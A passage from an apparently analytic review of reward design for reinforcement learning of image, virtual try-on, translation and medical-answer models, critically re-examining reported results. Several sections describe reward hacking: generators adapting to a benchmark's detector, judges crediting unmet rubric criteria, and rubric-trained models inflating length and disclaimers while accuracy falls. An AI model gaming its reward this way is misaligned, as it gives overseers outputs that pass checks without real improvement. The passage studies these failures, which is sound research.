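Training with Pref-GRPO gives a UniGenBench score 5.84 points higher than training on the plain UnifiedReward score. Converting scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 of those points, and switching to UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that compares pictures directly, accounts for the rest. On GenEval, the conversion adds 0.85 points, which is less than the one or two points by which GenEval scores can vary between random seeds.

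The sample pictures support Wang and colleagues better than the scores do. With the converted scores, the pictures darkened much less, although the scorer was the same. The HPSv2 run, by contrast, collapsed at around step 160 while its reward kept rising.

In another run, they reversed a random 10% of the comparisons. The final model scored only 1.54 points lower on UniGenBench and 0.41 lower on GenEval. Random errors at that rate did far less harm than a scorer's consistent bias toward bright colours.

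Yes-or-no checks prevent very small differences in score. With ten equally weighted checks, two pictures either tie or differ by at least 0.1, so a slight change in colour can't separate them unless it changes a verdict. But one wrong verdict in an otherwise tied group is still fully magnified.

### Checklists written for each prompt

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an image model with a reward equal to the share of criteria that each picture meets. To write the criteria, OpenAI's o4-mini reads the prompt several times, with the aspects of quality in a different order each time. It proposes ten criteria per reading, then picks the ten most important from the pool. It also marks each criterion as met or not for every picture. Unlike GenEval's rules, these criteria can cover style and realism as well as objects.

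They trained two generators built on language models, Phi3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion), and compared several rewards on GenEval:

| Reward | Phi3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.2 | 52.4 |
| CLIPScore | 80.9 | 56.7 |
| HPSv2 | 80.4 | 55.6 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.0 | 57.3 |
| Generated checklist | 84.7 | 60.1 |

The checklist beat the best single-score reward in the table by 3.8 points with Phi3 and 2.9 with Qwen2.5. On counting prompts, it raised Phi3's score from 45.6 to 61.3, while UnifiedReward lowered it to 41.6. The checklist didn't improve the smaller generator's counting score, which was 25.0 before training and 24.7 after.

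Like the comparison between TIFA and CLIPScore, this one changes the judge as well as the method. o4-mini is far more capable than the CLIP model behind HPSv2, and the table has no run in which o4-mini gives each picture one overall grade. Such a run would repeat, for images, the experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, in which the same judge gave both kinds of reward.

Training with HPSv2 improved both of these generators on GenEval but made FLUX.1-dev worse in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The starting model or the length of training could explain the difference, so one run is weak evidence about single-score rewards in general.

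### Do the gains carry over to other judges?

Neither Feng and colleagues' experiment nor Pref-GRPO used GenEval's detector in the reward, so their generators could not learn that detector's mistakes. Flow-GRPO, however, used the same detector to train its generator and later to test it.

Some of what the model learned clearly generalised. Liu and colleagues trained one version on 60 kinds of object, and its score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A version trained to draw two to four objects improved from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts asking for five or six. However, both tests used the same detector as the training.

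On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the gains were uneven. Scores rose from 0.285 to 0.545 for left-right and above-below positions, and from 0.593 to 0.675 for numbers. Colour improved by 0.04, non-spatial relations barely changed, and texture fell slightly. The gains carried over best to skills that the reward had checked. This is encouraging, but the earlier T2I-CompBench relies on CLIP-based or detector-based metrics, so its successor may miss some of the same errors as GenEval.

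The score of 0.95 is itself high enough to make me suspect that the generator adapted to the detector. Kamath and colleagues found GenEval scores of only 80–87% even when people judged nearly all of a recent generator's pictures correct. A generator that drew everything correctly, without regard to the detector, would therefore probably score below 90%. To reach 95%, it must also make objects easy for the detector to recognise, by placing them well apart and showing them in familiar views. That fits the plain, object-centred scenes that Hong and colleagues saw with a different detector. Such pictures may be correct, but part of the improvement then comes from making objects easier for the detector to recognise.

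A generator can reach nearly the same score without any training. *RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves FLUX.1-dev unchanged and searches for better pictures. A language model turns the prompt into a checklist, and the system makes eight candidates per round, for up to four rounds. After each round, the model checks the best candidate against the list, using captions, object boxes and depth estimates from other vision tools. The system then rewrites the prompt or edits the picture based on the failed items. A separate verifier chooses the best candidate and the final picture, using one overall score for how well a picture matches the prompt.

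RAISE raised the GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.94, using an average of 18.6 pictures per prompt. Generating 32 pictures and keeping the one with the best overall score reached 0.85. The checklist was especially useful for positions, where RAISE scored 0.83 and plain selection 0.52. Even plain selection optimises for the score, so it also favours pictures that the scorer overrates. RAISE doesn't use GenEval's detector, but pictures that RAISE's tools can read easily are probably easy for that detector to read too.

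Jiang and colleagues also tested RAISE on DrawBench with other metrics. VQAScore rose from 0.778 to 0.885, and ImageReward and HPSv2 rose slightly, with no sign of the damage that training without a penalty caused. The earlier caution about those metrics and broken limbs also applies here.

GenEval 2 would be a better test, since it has harder prompts and a VQA judge instead of the old detector, but Liu and colleagues couldn't use it because Flow-GRPO came out first. Mun and colleagues tested RAISE on it with a newer generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B. The geometric Soft-TIFA score rose from 34.16 to 52.23, and the arithmetic score from 79.06 to 86.28. The gain carries over, but 52.23 out of 100 is far below the 0.94 out of 1 on the older benchmark, even allowing for the harder prompts and different generator. It is also well below EPIC's 71.46. Unlike EPIC, RAISE revises its list after every round,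 and Mun and colleagues point out that one wrong verdict can change what later rounds try to achieve.

Even this judge isn't fully independent, because RAISE used Qwen3-VL-32B to check its pictures in that experiment, and the judge that Kamath and colleagues recommend for GenEval 2 belongs to the same model family. If the two models make the same mistakes, some of the 18-point gain comes from pictures that both misjudged.

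## Do error counts that work for evaluation also work as rewards?

The image checks described so far start from a list of what a picture should contain. A judge can also list what is wrong with the picture. Ikezogwo and colleagues argue that listing errors suits tasks with many good answers. For example, a dress can hang on a person in many ways, so a checklist based on one ideal picture would penalise other good ones, but a missing sleeve would be an error in any of them. They expect error counts to be steadier because there are fewer kinds of error than kinds of acceptable picture.

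In virtual try-on, the model gets a photo of a person and a picture of a garment, and generates a picture of the person wearing the garment. The garment picture is either *flat* (a product photo of the garment alone) or *non-flat* (a photo of somebody else wearing it), which is harder. Ikezogwo and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter image model on ordinary examples of this task, then trained copies of it with GRPO for 60 steps, each with a different reward. For each input, the model made 12 pictures, GPT-5-mini scored them, and the update used the four best and four worst.

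### Four rewards from one judge

For the *direct* reward, the judge gives the picture one overall score from 0 to 1. It is instructed to rate five aspects first: how well the garment fits the body, whether its colour and pattern are right, realism, lighting, and whether the face and background are unchanged. The overall score should be roughly their mean, or lower if something is catastrophically wrong. Training uses only the overall score.

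For the *rubric* reward, the judge writes 18 to 30 criteria for each pair of person and garment, and every rubric also includes a fixed set of checks for faults such as blur. An output gains up to 5 points for each criterion it meets and loses 2 to 5 for each listed fault it has. The reward is the total divided by the positive points available, clipped to between 0 and 1. The method follows Gunjal and colleagues, except that the judge has no reference answer to base the criteria on.

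In *explicit error counting*, the judge lists the errors it sees, gives each one a weight between 0 and 1 for severity, and assigns it to one of the five aspects. A formula then turns the list into a score. The main text describes a score that falls as the total weight of the errors rises. But the appendix of Ikezogwo and colleagues gives a different formula:

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5}\left(\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{k=1}^{n_a} w_{ak}\right)$$

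where $n_a$ is the number of errors listed under aspect $a$ and $w_{ak}$ is the weight of each. This formula averages the weights instead of adding them, so finding another error can raise the reward. If the only error is a missing sleeve with a weight of 1, the reward is 0.80. If the judge also notices a slightly crooked button with a weight of 0.1, under the same aspect, the average weight falls to 0.55 and the reward rises to 0.89.

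It isn't clear that the training code used this formula. In one group the paper details, pictures with 0, 2, 11, 15 and 17 errors got rewards of 1.000, 0.874, 0.308, 0.057 and 0.000. These are close to one minus the number of errors divided by 17, so the code may have added up the weights of each picture's errors and scaled that total by the worst picture's total.

Ikezogwo and colleagues prefer *implicit error counting*, in which the judge does not output its error counts and the reward is the mean of its five aspect scores. The judge also writes short labels for the errors after giving the scores, but these are not used to calculate the reward.

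### Group calibration

Ikezogwo and colleagues adjust the implicit and explicit rewards within each group before GRPO uses them. They call this *group calibration*:

$$z_i = \frac{R_i - \text{median}(R)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(R) + \varepsilon} \qquad\qquad R_i^{\text{cal}} = 0.05 + 0.95\,\sigma(z_i)$$

MAD is the median distance of the rewards from their median, $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If five pictures score 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90, the median is 0.75 and the MAD is 0.05. The calibrated rewards are 0.08, 0.37, 0.53, 0.68 and 0.89.

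The stated purpose of the calibration is to remove differences in scale between prompts. But GRPO already rescales the rewards within each group, so the first step of the calibration has no effect by itself. Only the logistic function changes the advantages, mostly by limiting extreme scores. In the example, it changes the advantage of the worst picture from −1.73 to −1.56.

The experimental results fit this. On non-flat references, implicit counting scored 5.20 with calibration and 5.26 without it on the paper's main error measure, where lower is better. The uncalibrated version did slightly better on lighting and on preserving the face and background. Calibration also can't correct a wrong ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the pictures in a group.

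### Cascaded Error Counting

The main measure is Cascaded Error Counting, which Ikezogwo and colleagues use only for evaluation. It is also an explicit count, but the judge looks at several pictures for the same pair together and checks its work:

1. The judge lists the errors in a first block of pictures and marks each as major or minor.
2. A program merges labels that mean the same thing, such as "bleed" and "leak", into a shared pool.
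3. The judge looks at the same pictures again with the pool in view, adds errors it missed and corrects its earlier labels.
4. It then checks the remaining blocks against the pool, adding a new label only when nothing in the pool fits.

If the judge notices a missing sleeve in one picture, it has to check the sleeves in the others too. A major error counts as 5 and a minor one as 1, so a score of 5 could mean one major error or five minor ones. The judge can also go through all the pictures a second time with the finished pool, which helps with errors it first noticed in a late block.

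For the test, each model made eight pictures for each of 350 difficult pairs and both types of reference. The pairs are mismatched on purpose, such as a person in short sleeves and a long-sleeved garment. The judge was GPT-5, from the same family as the judge used in training. These are the mean weighted errors per picture:

| Reward | Flat references | Non-flat references |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
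| Explicit error counting | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Direct score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Explicit counting, the only reward that used a literal count of errors, produced no improvement. The rubric helped only on flat references, and the direct score did better than both. Implicit counting led to the fewest errors, but its reward is an average of five ratings, not a count. Ikezogwo and colleagues present implicit counting as extending countable criteria from evaluation to training, but their results are evidence against using the count itself as a reward, at least in the form they tried.

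### Why did explicit counting fail?

Around step 40 of the explicit run, the judge listed no errors for 24.5% of the 216 pictures sampled and as many as 26 errors for others. This was the worst period, since the share of empty lists was 12–16% early in training and 14.2% near the end.

The paper's example of such a group uses a brown tulle dress with long sheer sleeves. One picture lacked the sleeves, but the judge listed no errors, so it scored a perfect 1.000. Another picture had the sleeves, but the judge listed a flattened skirt and a visible seam, so it scored 0.874. GRPO would therefore reinforce leaving out the sleeves more strongly than drawing them.

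Independent mistakes can't easily explain so many empty lists. If a picture has five visible errors and the judge independently overlooks each one 30% of the time, it would miss all five with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.2%. An empty-list rate near 25% suggests that the judge tends to overlook errors together, for example by ending the list before naming any. A few of the pictures may have been flawless, but probably not a quarter of them, because the trained model's pictures had as many errors as the starting model's.

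A fixed checklist limits this problem because the judge has to answer every question about every picture. It may answer "Does the dress have long sleeves?" wrongly, but it can't skip the sleeves. Cascaded Error Counting gets some of the same benefit by building a list as it goes.

Ikezogwo and colleagues mainly blame the wording of the labels, which can lead the judge to count one error twice under different names. That may explain some very long lists, but it can't explain the empty ones.

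They also point out that the error labels from the implicit judge were much steadier. At the same stage of training, each picture received between 1 and 10 labels, with a median of 5, and at most a tenth of the pictures received more than 6. But these labels describe pictures from a different model, and the judge wrote them after scoring five aspects, so it may simply have written about one label per aspect. Running both prompts several times on the same pictures would have shown which is more repeatable.

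Another weakness of the rubric reward was that many of its items could fail to distinguish between pictures. In the example with the tulle dress, 19 of the rubric's 37 items were general checks for faults such as ghosting or banding, and every picture passed them. The two highest-scoring pictures both had a misplaced neckline, while some with better garments scored lower. Yazdani and colleagues found the same problem in text, where most criteria got the same verdict for every output in a group.

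### Is implicit counting better than a direct score?

Implicit counting leads the direct score by only 0.06 weighted errors on flat references and 0.08 on non-flat ones, while scores for individual pictures have a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 1.7. If all 2,800 pictures per model and reference type were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.04, but it is probably larger because eight pictures share each pair. This estimate also leaves out variation between training runs. Ikezogwo and colleagues average over two runs, but these appear to be evaluation runs, not training runs.

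Other training choices mattered more. When the update used all 12 pictures in a group instead of the best and worst four, implicit counting improved from 5.31 to 4.80 on flat references but worsened slightly on non-flat ones, from 5.20 to 5.27.

The two rewards are also very similar. Both come from prompts that list the same five aspects, with a score for each. The implicit reward differs in that its prompt includes an instruction to count errors, it is the exact mean of the aspect scores instead of an overall score near that mean, and it has calibration. Any of these differences could explain a small lead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting.

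The main measure counts errors, so it may favour a model trained to avoid the errors that a judge counts. However, the model trained with implicit counting also beat the other models on the kinds of score used to train them. On flat references, its direct score from GPT-5 was 0.854, compared with 0.840 for the model trained with direct scores. Its rubric score was 0.875, compared with 0.826 for the model trained with rubrics.

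Ikezogwo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from another family, but only for non-flat references and without explicit counting. The order of the other three rewards stayed the same, with 5.38 weighted errors for implicit counting, 5.55 for direct scoring and 5.91 for the rubric, compared with 7.11 for the starting model. Qwen's direct scores for the first two were equal, at 0.919.

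This check is weaker than it looks because the overall averages don't match the stated mix of garments. The 350 pairs include 79 tops, 122 lower garments and 149 dresses, but the averages are close to those for dresses alone, as they would be if dresses made up at least nine in ten pictures. The table shows the overall averages for non-flat references, recalculated from the averages for the three garment types in the stated proportions.

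| Reward | GPT-5, as reported | GPT-5, stated mix | Qwen, as reported | Qwen, stated mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.49 | 5.60 | 7.11 | 7.04 |
| Explicit error counting | 5.72 | 5.47 | – | – |
| Rubric | 5.53 | 5.62 | 5.91 | 5.61 |
| Direct score | 5.28 | 5.32 | 5.55 | 5.98 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.20 | 5.47 | 5.38 | 5.71 |

With the stated mix, direct scoring is best when GPT-5 is the judge, and explicit counting does as well as implicit counting. When Qwen is the judge, the rubric is best. On flat references, the same adjustment increases implicit counting's lead over direct scoring to 0.18 (5.02 against 5.20), and explicit counting still does worse than the starting model. The paper doesn't explain the reported averages, though there may be a good reason for them. The second judge's results support the claim that all three rewards it covered improved the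 model, but they can't settle which was best.

Two standard test sets, VITON-HD and DressCode, include real photos of people wearing the garments, so fixed formulas can measure how close the generated pictures come to them without an AI judge. With four measures on each set, the model trained with implicit counting did better than the one trained with direct scores on five of the eight comparisons and worse on three. Most of the differences were small.

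### What did people think?

The human study tested how well Cascaded Error Counting chooses the best picture from a group. Annotators ranked the pictures in 25 groups of eight, all from the starting model. The pooled count picked the annotators' favourite in 60% of groups, compared with 30% for direct scoring, 30% for a rubric and 12.5% expected by chance. The study did not test whether people prefer the trained model.

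A rate of 30% can't be a simple count out of 25 groups, because it would mean 7.5 groups. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 10%, and the appendix doesn't explain why. Ikezogwo and colleagues may have rounded 7 or 8 out of 25, or the rates may come from only ten groups, in which case the result is six favourites against three. Either way, the sample is too small to show that the pooled count is twice as good.

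The pooled count also had the advantage of being based on several pictures viewed together, while the direct judge was given one at a time. For Motwani and colleagues' stories, comparing outputs helped much more than separating the criteria, and the same could be true here. Ikezogwo and colleagues leave a human study of the trained model's pictures to future work.

### Was training steadier?

Ikezogwo and colleagues describe the reward curve for implicit counting as smooth and monotonic, and the curves for direct scoring and the rubric as noisier. This is their main evidence that implicit counting makes a more stable reward. In their appendix, however, they say the rubric tends to stabilise training. If the curves show calibrated rewards, as the appendix indicates, they can't show whether the pictures improved, because the calibration formula always gives a picture at its group's median 0.525,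 however good or bad the group is. The calibrated reward rose by only 0.018 over the 60 steps.

The uncalibrated scores, however, peaked near step 40 on all five aspects. By step 60, realism had fallen back to its starting level and lighting was slightly below its own. Weighted errors on flat references, the main measure, fell from 6.02 to 4.80 by step 40, then rose to 5.31 by step 60. The model had lost about two fifths of its gain, while its calibrated reward was still above its starting value.

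The rubric-trained model also got worse after step 40. The share of rubric items that its pictures failed rose from 3% to 15% by step 60, and to 19% by the end of the run. Ikezogwo and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge scored pictures of similar quality inconsistently. A simpler explanation is that the pictures got worse. Their own measure supports this, since the model's weighted errors rose from 5.06 at step 40 to 5.60 at step 60.

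### Could the pooled count be a reward?

Ikezogwo and colleagues never trained a model on Cascaded Error Counting, so their experiment leaves open whether a careful explicit count can work as a reward. The count that failed came from a single look at each picture, with no shared list and no second check.

GRPO seems well suited to a pooled count, because it doesn't matter in GRPO if a picture's score depends on the rest of the group. A pooled count needn't take many calls to the judge either. With 12 pictures in blocks of four, the first block takes two calls and the other two blocks take one each, so a group takes four calls, compared with twelve for implicit counting. However, each call is longer, and the calls have to run one after another.

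If the judge adds an imaginary error to the pool, however, it may then count that error in every picture. This would do little harm if all the scores fell equally, but it would distort the ranking if the judge counted the error in only some pictures.

### How translators count errors

Machine translation has a longer history of counting errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each wrong stretch of text and records the error's type, such as mistranslation or omission, and its severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score, usually with a weight of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, the same weights as in Cascaded Error Counting.

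*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM annotators of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. It describes this as significantly better than agreement on two kinds of overall rating, Scalar Quality Metric and Direct Assessment. This supports error counts made by people, although 0.412 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

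Results depend on who does the rating as well as on the method. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators who could see the whole document marked errors in more than 100,000 translated segments. Professionals and crowdworkers also gave overall ratings on a seven-point scale, and the crowdworkers' ratings correlated poorly with the MQM scores from the marked errors. Comparing professionals' error counts with crowdworkers' ratings would mix the effect of training with the effect of method, so the professionals' overall ratings are the fairer comparison.

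MQM also has safeguards that explicit error counting lacked. Two or three annotators mark each segment using a fixed hierarchy of error types, and MQM averages their scores. In explicit error counting, GPT-5-mini generated its own error labels and evaluated each output only once.

### A separate reward for every word

Unlike a total, an error list can also show where an output went wrong. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) introduced this idea to training language models from human feedback. It argues that one reward for a long text is a sparse signal, and that people find it hard to compare two texts overall when each has a different mixture of faults. Marking the type and location of each fault identifies which part the training algorithm should change.

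Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to translation in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They used xCOMET, a model that gives a translation an overall score and marks its errors as minor, major or critical. This let them compare three rewards from the same model: the overall score, a single score calculated from the marked errors, and a separate reward for each word based on the severity of any error it belongs to.

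Ramos, Almeida and colleagues fine-tuned three translation models, NLLB, Tower and Gemma, on human translations, then trained them with PPO. The table shows scores on COMET22, a related automatic metric. WMT and IWSLT are collections of test translations.

| Test and model | Fine-tuning only | Overall score | Score from errors | Reward for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT18 English–German, NLLB | 87.18 | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
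| WMT18 German–English, NLLB | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| IWSLT17 English–French, NLLB | 86.01 | 86.03 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| IWSLT17 French–English, NLLB | 88.22 | 88.30 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| WMT24 English–German, NLLB | 65.20 | 65.50 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| WMT24 English–German, Tower | 72.18 | 72.73 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
| WMT24 English–German, Gemma | 69.86 | 70.82 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

The two middle columns are a more direct test of this section's question than the try-on experiment. With the same judge and one reward per sentence, a score built from errors was no better than an overall score. Results differ by at most 0.08 points on the first four tests, and the overall score is slightly ahead on the last three. The improvement came from giving each word its own reward.

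The result for the two French tests doesn't fit. Rewards for each word lowered chrF, which measures character sequences shared with a human translation, from about 67.6 to 60–61, while BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, rose. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues suggest that their method improves words at the expense of characters, but such a large drop in chrF is hard to reconcile with a rise in BLEU.

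### The weights from evaluation didn't work in training

The gains from rewarding each word also depended on abandoning the standard MQM weights. On the English–French test, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues tried five ways of turning severity into rewards:

| Reward for a word that is correct / in a minor / major / critical error | COMET22 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 86.01 |
| 0 / −1 / −5 / −25 (standard MQM) | 85.97 |
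| 1 / −1 / −1 / −1 | 85.87 |
| 8 / 4 / 2 / 1 | 87.17 |
| 25 / 5 / 1 / 0 | 82.20 |
| −1 / −2 / −4 / −8 | 85.90 |

Weights that work well for evaluating translations did not improve on fine-tuning alone when used as rewards. Only the 8/4/2/1 scale did. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues attribute this to its gradual steps, since a jump from −5 to −25 can make learning unstable. Gradual steps can't be the whole reason, because the last scale in the table also doubles at every step and did no better than standard MQM.

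The sign of the rewards may matter. On the successful scale, even a word in a critical error earns a point, so a longer translation can score higher. Eight correct words earn 64 points, and adding two words in critical errors raises the total to 66. Negative rewards favor shorter translations, because stopping early avoids further penalties. PPO's estimate of the expected reward and its limit on the size of each update may weaken both effects. But the 25/5/1/0 scale also has no negative rewards, and it did much worse than no reinforcement learning, so five results on one language pair don't show a simple rule.

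### Did people notice, and was training more stable?

Two professional translators scored 200 English–German translations by NLLB from 0 to 100. One gave an average of 66.9 to the model trained with a reward for each word and 66.8 to the model trained on overall scores. The other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. Both translators scored fine-tuning alone lower, at 64.5 and 54.2. So for these fairly short texts, the 1.09-point lead on COMET22 made no clear difference to the translators' scores.

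A second study with Tower, which included longer source texts of up to 1,000 characters or words (the unit isn't stated), gave a clearer result. Training with rewards for each word beat training with a single score by 2.3 points, with an average of 82.6. The lead was larger for longer texts, as expected from the argument about sparse rewards. A single score gives less guidance about each word as the text gets longer.

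The evidence on stability is weaker. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues show that the average reward rises more steadily with a reward for each word than with one for each sentence, but they warn that the scales of the two curves aren't comparable, because the rewards differ in how detailed they are and in how the training code limits them. An average over many words per sentence would also tend to look smoother than an average of one score per sentence, even if the models learned equally well.

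Later translation projects ran into instability that has little to do with whether the reward counts errors. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combined xCOMET with an overall score from a language model, and added a repetition penalty because models began to repeat themselves late in training. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), gradients vanished when standard GRPO started from a fine-tuned model. The developers switched to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, restored a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and used the average of two overall metrics as the reward.

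*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports a "catastrophic collapse" in Tibetan after long training, when the rewards within a group became almost identical. Setting a minimum of 0.0001 for GRPO's divisor didn't prevent it. Counting errors wouldn't necessarily help, because translations with the same number of errors also get identical rewards.

Some developers do split up the score. *Mending the Holes* (2026) adds separate checks for the output language and for matching words to an automatic quality score, because models had learned to exploit the score when it was used alone. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes the successor to Hunyuan-MT, which replaced a single overall score with ratings for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness that are combined into one reward. Its judge checks for omissions and mistranslations but returns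 ratings instead of a list of errors, so it is closer to implicit error counting than to MQM.

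## Which is easier to game, a checklist or a single score?

A model can raise a single score with anything the judge favours, whether or not it improves the answer. Judge models tend to favour long answers, flattery and assurances that the answer is good, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

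A model can score highly on a checklist by mentioning the listed items and neglecting everything else. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain checks whether the reply tells the user to call an ambulance, asks how long the pain has lasted and mentions causes other than the heart. A reply that does all three gets full marks even if it also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Flattery or length may also sway a judge's verdicts on separate criteria, as they may sway a single score, so a checklist can have both problems at once.

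### How an incomplete list can lower quality

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a mathematical argument about incomplete lists in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value a set of attributes of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. If the reward is continuous and always rises with each listed attribute, and if optimisation converges, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum.

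When the optimisation finishes, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above it, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources on a listed attribute and get a higher reward.

Suppose a writer has 10 units of effort to divide between coverage $x$ and accuracy $y$, and the quality of an answer is $xy$. A checklist measures only coverage. If the writer starts with $x = 2$ and $y = 5$, 3 units are unused, so coverage can rise to 5 without reducing accuracy, and quality rises from 10 to 25. Increasing coverage further requires taking effort from accuracy. Quality then falls to 16 at $x = 8$ and to zero at $x = 10$, even though the checklist score keeps rising.

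The unlisted attributes can reach their minimum without doing much harm if that minimum is tolerable. But by a further theorem, roughly stated, optimisation pushes the true value below any chosen level if the unlisted attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot offset unlimited losses.

Rubric rewards don't fully meet these assumptions. A yes-or-no checklist has a maximum score, and a response that reaches it gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy. Training may also stop long before it converges, and a model may be able to cover more points without becoming less accurate. The theorem therefore describes a tendency and doesn't predict how far a particular model will decline.

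The argument also applies to single scores. A judge that overlooks accuracy when it gives an overall grade is in effect using an incomplete checklist that nobody can read. The theorem doesn't apply to a judge that gives every valued quality some weight, although the weights may still be badly wrong.

### When the judge misapplies a criterion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two problems with rubric rewards. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judge applies every criterion correctly.

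The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 science prompts in others. Every prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. For responses from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

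Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the share also rose by about 25 points for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

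Chance may explain part of the rise. Once real improvement slows, verdicts that change by chance make up more of the newly credited criteria, so the share can rise even if the model isn't exploiting the judge any more than before. But the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

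The judges made similar kinds of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups:

- **Partly met (36%).** A criterion might require a reply to recommend an ambulance and warn against driving, and the judge passes a reply that does only one of these.
- **Never stated (35%).** The judge infers a claim or a reason that the response doesn't give.
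- **Not precise enough (29%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

The difference between the two judges is more certain than the exact error rates. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on other responses, GPT-OSS-120B had macro-F1 scores of about 80 out of 100, the same as the members of the panel. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So when GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the panel isn't clearly right.

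### When the rubric leaves something out

To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model on 500 prompts. The same three panel models judged the answers with and without the rubric. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original on 78.4% without it. On 432 prompts, a majority chose a winner under both methods, and on 304 of those it chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

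The judges without the rubric also rated five aspects of each answer and its overall quality from 1 to 7. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this test on HealthBench prompts:

| | Medical prompts: original | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
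| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The weighting of the training rubrics likely explains this. Criteria that require an answer to contain something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

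This pattern fits the argument about incomplete lists, since completeness rose while conciseness, which had little weight in the rubrics, fell sharply. But the evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on errors to see whether the decline disappeared.

The judges without the rubric also had criteria. They were instructed to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer, and they then found that same fault. They also rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, so a longer answer could get a lower rating even if its error rate was no higher. In a separate analysis of the claims in each answer, meeting more of the "contains something" criteria correlated with the number of incorrect claims (0.20) but hardly at all with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.008). The trained model may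 therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more.

That is still a real fault in medical advice. Judge models usually favour long answers, so ordinary length bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter ones. But no people compared the answers, so it is uncertain how many patients or doctors would prefer the original model.

Overall quality fell less with a better judge, but it still fell. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

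The HealthBench results also show that a checklist benchmark is a poor test for omissions. The trained medical model's official score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

### Training against a single score

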